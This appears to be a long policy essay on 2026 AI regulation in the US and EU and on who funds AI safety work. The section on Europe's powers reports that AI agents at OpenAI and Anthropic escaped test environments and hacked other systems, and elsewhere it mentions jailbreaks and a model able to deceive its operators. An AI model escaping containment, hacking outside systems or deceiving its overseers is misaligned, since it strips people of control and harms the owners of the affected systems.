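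The results do weaken the threat that made the money influential. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency committees influence Congress largely because members fear them, and that they protect this reputation by spending on candidates who would have won anyway. A legislator considering a strict AI bill in 2027 will know that $8 million can help end a career, but also that the seat in that race went to someone with much the same position. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

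### The American turn of June 2026

Meanwhile, the federal government acquired more control over frontier models than any of these bills had yet given it, without going through Congress. The administration had mostly opposed new constraints on developers until April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities.

On 2 June Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A separate clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental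 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order is narrower than SB 53. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so it gives no grounds for covering a model that is poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators. Within days, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the president was relying on broad discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish a proposal, take comments and can be sued over the result.

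On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The foreign policy think tank CFR notes that the ban also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

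Accounts of the reason differ. CFR reports a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. GovCon Wire cites a report that officials worried about jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Officials were reacting to a danger in the model if jailbreaks were the reason, but if they objected to the Korean deal, they were enforcing a requirement that appeared in no published rule.

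Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, and the company restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The first commitment GovCon Wire lists is access and evaluation before release. Trump's order describes this as voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while two of its products were off the market.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 without waiting for a letter. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

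### Is it licensing?

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company may not sell a product until an official approves it. The law sets the criteria, the company can appeal, and outsiders can see who got a licence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now controls releases in much this way, and that no company that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as optional. Conservative and libertarian critics largely agree. AEI, a conservative think tank, sees "an ad hoc licensing regime", and R Street calls the June letter the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) more mildly questioned how voluntary the review really is.

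The critics have the better argument about how companies now have to behave, because a developer that launches without the government's agreement risks losing its product overnight and can reduce that risk only by asking first. The administration can answer that the order does not require developers to apply, and that it used an old power against a specific danger. The evidence for licensing is also limited to two cases within a month, one letter and one request.

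The system lacks the parts of licensing that protect the public and the companies. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Two months later, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which needs early access to American models for its tests.

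Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a model before an election, or who holds back one company's model while a competitor his family has invested in goes ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic, a company it was regulating, in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

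The legal basis for the controls is doubtful as well. When a researcher in Seoul gets an answer from a model running in Virginia, the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, never leave the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether this counts as an export. A legal analysis in Lawfare argues that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled "technology", but that this would probably not justify cutting off every foreign user. Commerce withdrew the controls after negotiations, so the question remains open.

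The episode unsettled the industry's alliance with the president. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some companies wanted to return to the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors. The government had also shown that it could take a model away from the public within hours, a power many safety advocates had wanted it to have for years. But officials had given no sign that they would use that power against a hard-to-control model if it posed no threat to computer networks.

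### Anthropic's bill

Companies had a new reason to want a federal law, since a statute would at least define what the government could do. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the bill and the reaction to it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would examine models but would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

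Requiring a court's approval is a sensible response to what happened in June, and the Center for American Progress, which has no stake in Anthropic, also wants judicial review. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. When a developer has just finished training a model, officials may have good evidence that it could help someone make a pathogen but no evidence that anyone is about to try. A judge who applied the word strictly would have to let the release go ahead, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them.

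If evaluators need no licence and a developer can choose and pay any of them, those who want more work have a reason to be lenient, and a regulator has no licence to revoke. The leaked bill lends some support to the charge of regulatory capture, since Anthropic was asking for rules that would restrain the government more tightly than some rival proposals. But the bill is poor evidence that Anthropic does not mean its warnings, because a developer that had just lost two products for 19 days would want protection from arbitrary orders whatever it believed about AI.

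### Europe's powers

The European Union took the slower course of legislating first, and its AI Act became law in 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include threats to public safety and to fundamental rights. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

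The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, several hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

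AI ethics shaped the EU's original AI Act more than AI safety did, and the act included rules on the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of those rules but left the timetable for general-purpose models largely unchanged. Lobbying by companies that use AI probably explains this difference better than any preference for addressing catastrophic risk, because thousands of firms would have had to comply with the rules on uses, while only a few develop the largest models.

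The first test of the new powers concerns loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

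The companies may have a good defence. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, European regulators have strong powers over the models that companies sell but very little control over the more capable ones they keep for internal use. California's law covers internal models but lets officials do little about them. The Commission could answer that an agent is no longer just being tested once it attacks someone else's computers, and a court may have to decide.

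### What would survive a change of government

American executive measures are the easiest to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. A future president could revoke Trump's own order and the secret framework in the same way. The power behind the June letter would remain because it comes from export control law, but a future president could use it for a different purpose or not at all.

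| Measure | Who can undo it | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order and secret framework | The president alone | No, unless the next president finds them useful |
| Export controls on a particular model | The Commerce Department, or a court | The legal power probably will; particular controls last only as long as officials want them |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | Yes against a new governor, less surely against Congress |
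| EU duties for general-purpose models | The European Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Yes, though the Commission decides how hard to enforce them |

Newsom's departure from office in January 2027 poses little risk to SB 53. A new governor cannot repeal a statute, and the legislature has no obvious reason to do so, because the law costs the state little and its largest opponents have already adapted to it. The greater risk is that Congress will pre-empt it. A new Democratic majority may be less willing to override state laws without getting something in return, but several 2026 drafts combine pre-emption with federal safety rules, and Democrats might accept that exchange. Trump could veto any version he disliked until January 2029.

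A law can also remain in force while its enforcement weakens. In 1996 a new majority in Congress cut American family planning aid by a third without repealing the programme, and a future governor or Commission could similarly leave an AI office without engineers. Neither American party has so far made opposition to AI safety rules part of its identity, a protection that family planning lacked by 1996. A Republican president took Anthropic's models off the market, the House draft had a sponsor from each party, and both super PAC networks fund candidates from both parties. But most of the Republicans whom the two networks supported in the closest races lost, and if most supporters of AI safety rules in office are now Democrats, the next Republican majority will have less reason to keep the rules they pass.

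## Who pays for work on catastrophic AI risk

A newly elected government can undo many of the laws and offices that deal with AI, but it has less effect on the independent groups that work on catastrophic risk, because private donors fund most of them. In 2025, about 70% of known philanthropic funding for AI safety came through one foundation, Coefficient Giving, known until that November as Open Philanthropy.

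### The yearly totals

Nobody sends AI safety funders the same questions every year, as the UN did with population donors, so the series below combines several sources. Most of the figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of 13 funders. The row for Coefficient Giving uses the foundation's own totals from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The government row adds up the institutes' budgets, with pounds converted at $1.30. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

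| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | About 30 or less | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | No figure | 30 | Up to 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | No figure | 32 | 93 |
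| **Philanthropy listed** | – | **508** | **1,852** |
| British and American institutes | No figure | About 100 | About 90 |
| Companies' own safety teams | No figure | No figure | No figure |

By these figures, philanthropic funding will more than triple in 2026, but some of the increase is only planned. Longview, which advises rich donors, has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in AI grants in June but had not published a list of them by 1 November. Coefficient's growth is better established, since it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

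Definitions also differ. Coefficient's totals cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting people. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the foundation's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of what Coefficient reports. According to a reader's comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, the foundation's public grants database may have been missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. This could explain why outside counts can be so low, and it means that long-run charts based on the database deserve little trust.

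Coefficient also reports commitments, not payments. Its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years, so the 2026 total probably overstates what grantees will spend in 2026. Some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. These overlaps probably total tens of millions of dollars at most.

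Spending inside AI companies is the largest gap. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. A few years ago, when Anthropic had 164 employees, perhaps 10 to 40 worked on safety, at a cost of about $600,000 each per year. If the same proportion of its present 5,300 employees worked on safety at the same cost per person, Anthropic would spend between $190 million and $780 million a year. This is a crude guess, because the mix of staff has surely changed and AI salaries have risen. But it suggests that one company may spend as much on safety as several large foundations, and the company chooses which questions to study.

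Company support for outside researchers is smaller and less regular. The industry's joint AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with about $10 million and seems to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing time over five years, which it values at $250 million.

### A larger share than USAID's

Coefficient supplied 69% of the philanthropic total in 2025 and expects to supply about 54% in 2026. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million in 2026 and Longview only repeats its 2025 giving, Coefficient's share will be 63%. AI safety therefore depends on its largest funder at least as heavily as population programmes depended on USAID, which supplied about half of their outside money.

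In practice the dependence is probably greater. Foreign aid paid for only about a sixth of family planning programmes in 1982, and clinics could carry on with money from their own governments. Independent AI safety groups rarely have a second source of that size. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that groups such as Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

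Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion for all causes in 2025. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He contributes to Lightcone Commons as well, so a group that applies to all three may be asking the same donor for money.

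A dominant funder can act quickly. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Concentrated funding also gives a few people's judgment great weight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers do not want to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI, and in October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation of one grant because of the recipient's public statements. A funder can reasonably do that, but with so few large funders, campaigners have to be careful not to offend any of them.

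### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field lost a major donor, the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched that February. The fund's staff had said they would give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. By August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, and by September it had reported about $160 million in commitments to all its causes.

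FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Grantees lost money they were counting on, and many had to return what they had received since 11 August. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

AI safety lost at most tens of millions of dollars in grants already announced, but far more in expected growth, as family planning did after Cairo. No new donor of FTX's size replaced it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million in 2024, slightly more than the Future Fund had reported for all its causes. According to another comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, effective altruists' total giving fell after 2022 because of a decline in global health, while giving to other fields was stable or growing. Funding for AI safety therefore recovered within about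 two years, mainly because its largest funder gave much more.

### Pledges in Anthropic shares

A far larger fortune now exists. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sets of promises, all of them in shares.

| Who gives | What they have promised | When they can give | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
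| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | No timetable yet | The company has transferred the shares and will decide how to use them |
| Employees, with matching shares from Anthropic | About $23 billion from staff and $53 billion in matches, at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 | Staff have pledged the shares but may hold them for years in donor-advised funds |
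| Seven founders | 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | "Voluntary, revocable" |

A donor-advised fund is an account from which a donor recommends grants. The donor gets the tax benefit immediately, but no law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

TechCrunch estimated that the giving promised in the first two rows was worth $156 billion at $95 a share. At the 23 November price of $87.64, it was worth $144 billion. By 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which implies about $198 billion. The promised giving had gained about $54 billion on paper in eleven days, 29 times what all the philanthropic funders in the first table expect to give this year.

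Perhaps little of this money will fund work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said its fund might, for example, help workers who lose out to AI, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees' interests range from global health to animal welfare. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) describes a funnel in which the time it takes to sell shares, the rate of giving and the choice of causes each reduce the amount that reaches AI safety.

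If the employees' shares and the matches are worth $76 billion and donors give away a tenth of that each year, they would give $7.6 billion a year. Work on catastrophic AI risk would get $380 million a year if it received 5% of the gifts, and $1.9 billion if it received 25%, which is about as much as all the funders listed for 2026 combined. Nobody knows what the percentage will be. Donors may also give away less than a tenth each year, since Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" in giving away their fortunes.

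Like FTX's promises, the Anthropic pledges depend on the value of one company. But FTX was a fraud, whereas Anthropic has real revenue and anyone can buy its shares. A charity that sells donated shares also keeps the cash whatever happens to the company later. The pledges are unlikely to lose all their value, but they could quite possibly lose half. Groups that had hired staff because of the pledges would then be short of money. Pollard quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but those working in AI safety still rely too heavily on one.

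### Can shareholders' money pay for scrutiny?

AI safety groups test companies' models and criticise their conduct, so it matters whether the groups' income depends on those companies doing well. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for independent checks would shrink just as the need for them grew. The need would grow if the shares fell after a serious accident, but there would be less to check if they fell because AI had turned out less capable than investors hoped.

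Bass (2026), a critic writing on social media, accuses METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of being "on Anthropic's payroll". He says Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and is the main source of money for both METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He argues that METR's staff therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic.

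If his figure is right, METR's backers have a large financial interest in a company that METR may have to judge. But the grants come from shareholders rather than the company itself, and Bass gives no example of METR softening a finding. The funding also can't have begun as a way to promote the shares, because Campos and Schiff date Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme to 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The movement has not been especially loyal to Anthropic either, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between them.

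*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz himself fears Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too fast for society to control. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The transfer answers the suspicion of greed, but it does not reduce the non-profit's dependence on the shares, which is Bass's complaint.

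In October 2026 Coefficient went further and announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Manifund describes the policy as a way to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy free of any financial interest in the outcome. It is a good rule, but it may not cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought years earlier, which matter most.

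Anthropic's founders will have a different conflict of interest. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they plan to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a jointly owned company. Each founder can stay in that company while keeping as little as 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. They could therefore give away nearly all their wealth and still help to run Anthropic, which their grantees are supposed to criticise, although a separate trust can appoint most of its board.

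People also move between funders and companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move from the field's largest funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Such moves bring people who worry about catastrophe into the companies, but they also give grantmakers a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

A few funders have tried to avoid this. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and it pools gifts from more than a dozen donors so that none dominates. But the $100 million it hopes to give in 2026 would be about 5% of the philanthropic total.

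### Influence in Washington

Critics also accuse the donors of buying influence over policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to fund fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, makes a broader charge in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It says safety experts are using government ties, industry allies and media pressure to "insert themselves as overseers" of AI companies, much as it believes disinformation researchers did with social media.

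The donors have a reasonable defence. Scientific societies have paid for experts to work in Congress since the 1970s, and congressional offices choose whom to accept. Companies can afford far more lobbying than the safety groups. Berger adds that government moves too slowly to build the necessary expertise itself, and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

Berger also defends philanthropy as a way to fund "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but might not win a vote. This is a good reason to fund research but a weaker reason to pay people who help write laws, because a law also binds everyone who would have voted against it. Berger expects that regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy supports. The foundations behind the population movement similarly paid for foreign students to study demography.

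Federal policy so far does not suggest that donors control Washington. President Biden's successor revoked his AI order, the American testing centre has had little money, and the strictest federal action so far was against Anthropic. But the donors have bought access and expertise, and voters have a fair claim to know who pays the people advising their government.

### Money for ethics and the public interest

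Other foundations pay for most work on AI's present effects. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, launched a coalition called Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Ford, MacArthur and Mellon had also funded the International Women's Health Coalition, which led the feminist campaign before Cairo.

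If the coalition spends its $500 million evenly, it will give about $100 million a year. That is a fifth of what AI safety funders gave in 2025 and about a twentieth of what they expect to give in 2026. The comparison understates the money for ethics, because it leaves out universities and the foundations' separate grants. But some of the $500 million may be money the members would have spent on such work anyway.

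There is little sign that either field is taking the other's money. Both have grown, and their main donors are different people with different interests. A few grants cross between the fields. The Future of Life Institute gave $1.95 million in 2025 to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025 and, according to Granted AI's *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research*, $11 million to teams that apply AI to archaeology, history and literature.

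Competition is more likely over the new money from AI companies, because its owners have not yet decided which causes to fund. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. The public cares about that subject, and work on it does not require anyone to slow AI development, so Anthropic could easily put much more of its fund into it.

### How a growing total could hide a cut

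The population figures showed how much a broad heading can conceal. Suppose funders report these amounts as "AI safety", in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | 400 | 300 |
| Fraud and ordinary cybercrime | 50 | 500 |
| Chatbots and children | 30 | 400 |
| Job losses | 20 | 300 |
| **Total "AI safety"** | **500** | **1,500** |

Total funding triples, and a funder could announce this as a success. But the money for preventing catastrophe falls by a quarter even before inflation, and its share drops from 80% to 20%. Every other item in the table may be worth its cost. The danger is that people who care about catastrophe will see the total and stop asking for more money to prevent it.

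Some counts of AI safety funding already include commercial investment. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts $626 million of investment in companies for 2025, more than all the philanthropy listed for that year. Those investors presumably expect to make money from products that customers want, and few customers will pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

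The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers defence against biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. The foundation describes economic effects as part of the same agenda. Defence against biological threats and cyberattacks could well prevent a catastrophe, but a study of teenagers' chatbot habits would not. Manifund counts the whole $250 million it expects from the foundation this year as AI safety.

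A database of individual grants could separate these purposes. Manifund runs one, called Trace, but AI assigns most of its cause labels, and some of its totals are guesses because the funders do not report them. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation could solve much of the problem by publishing every grant with its purpose and the years it covers.
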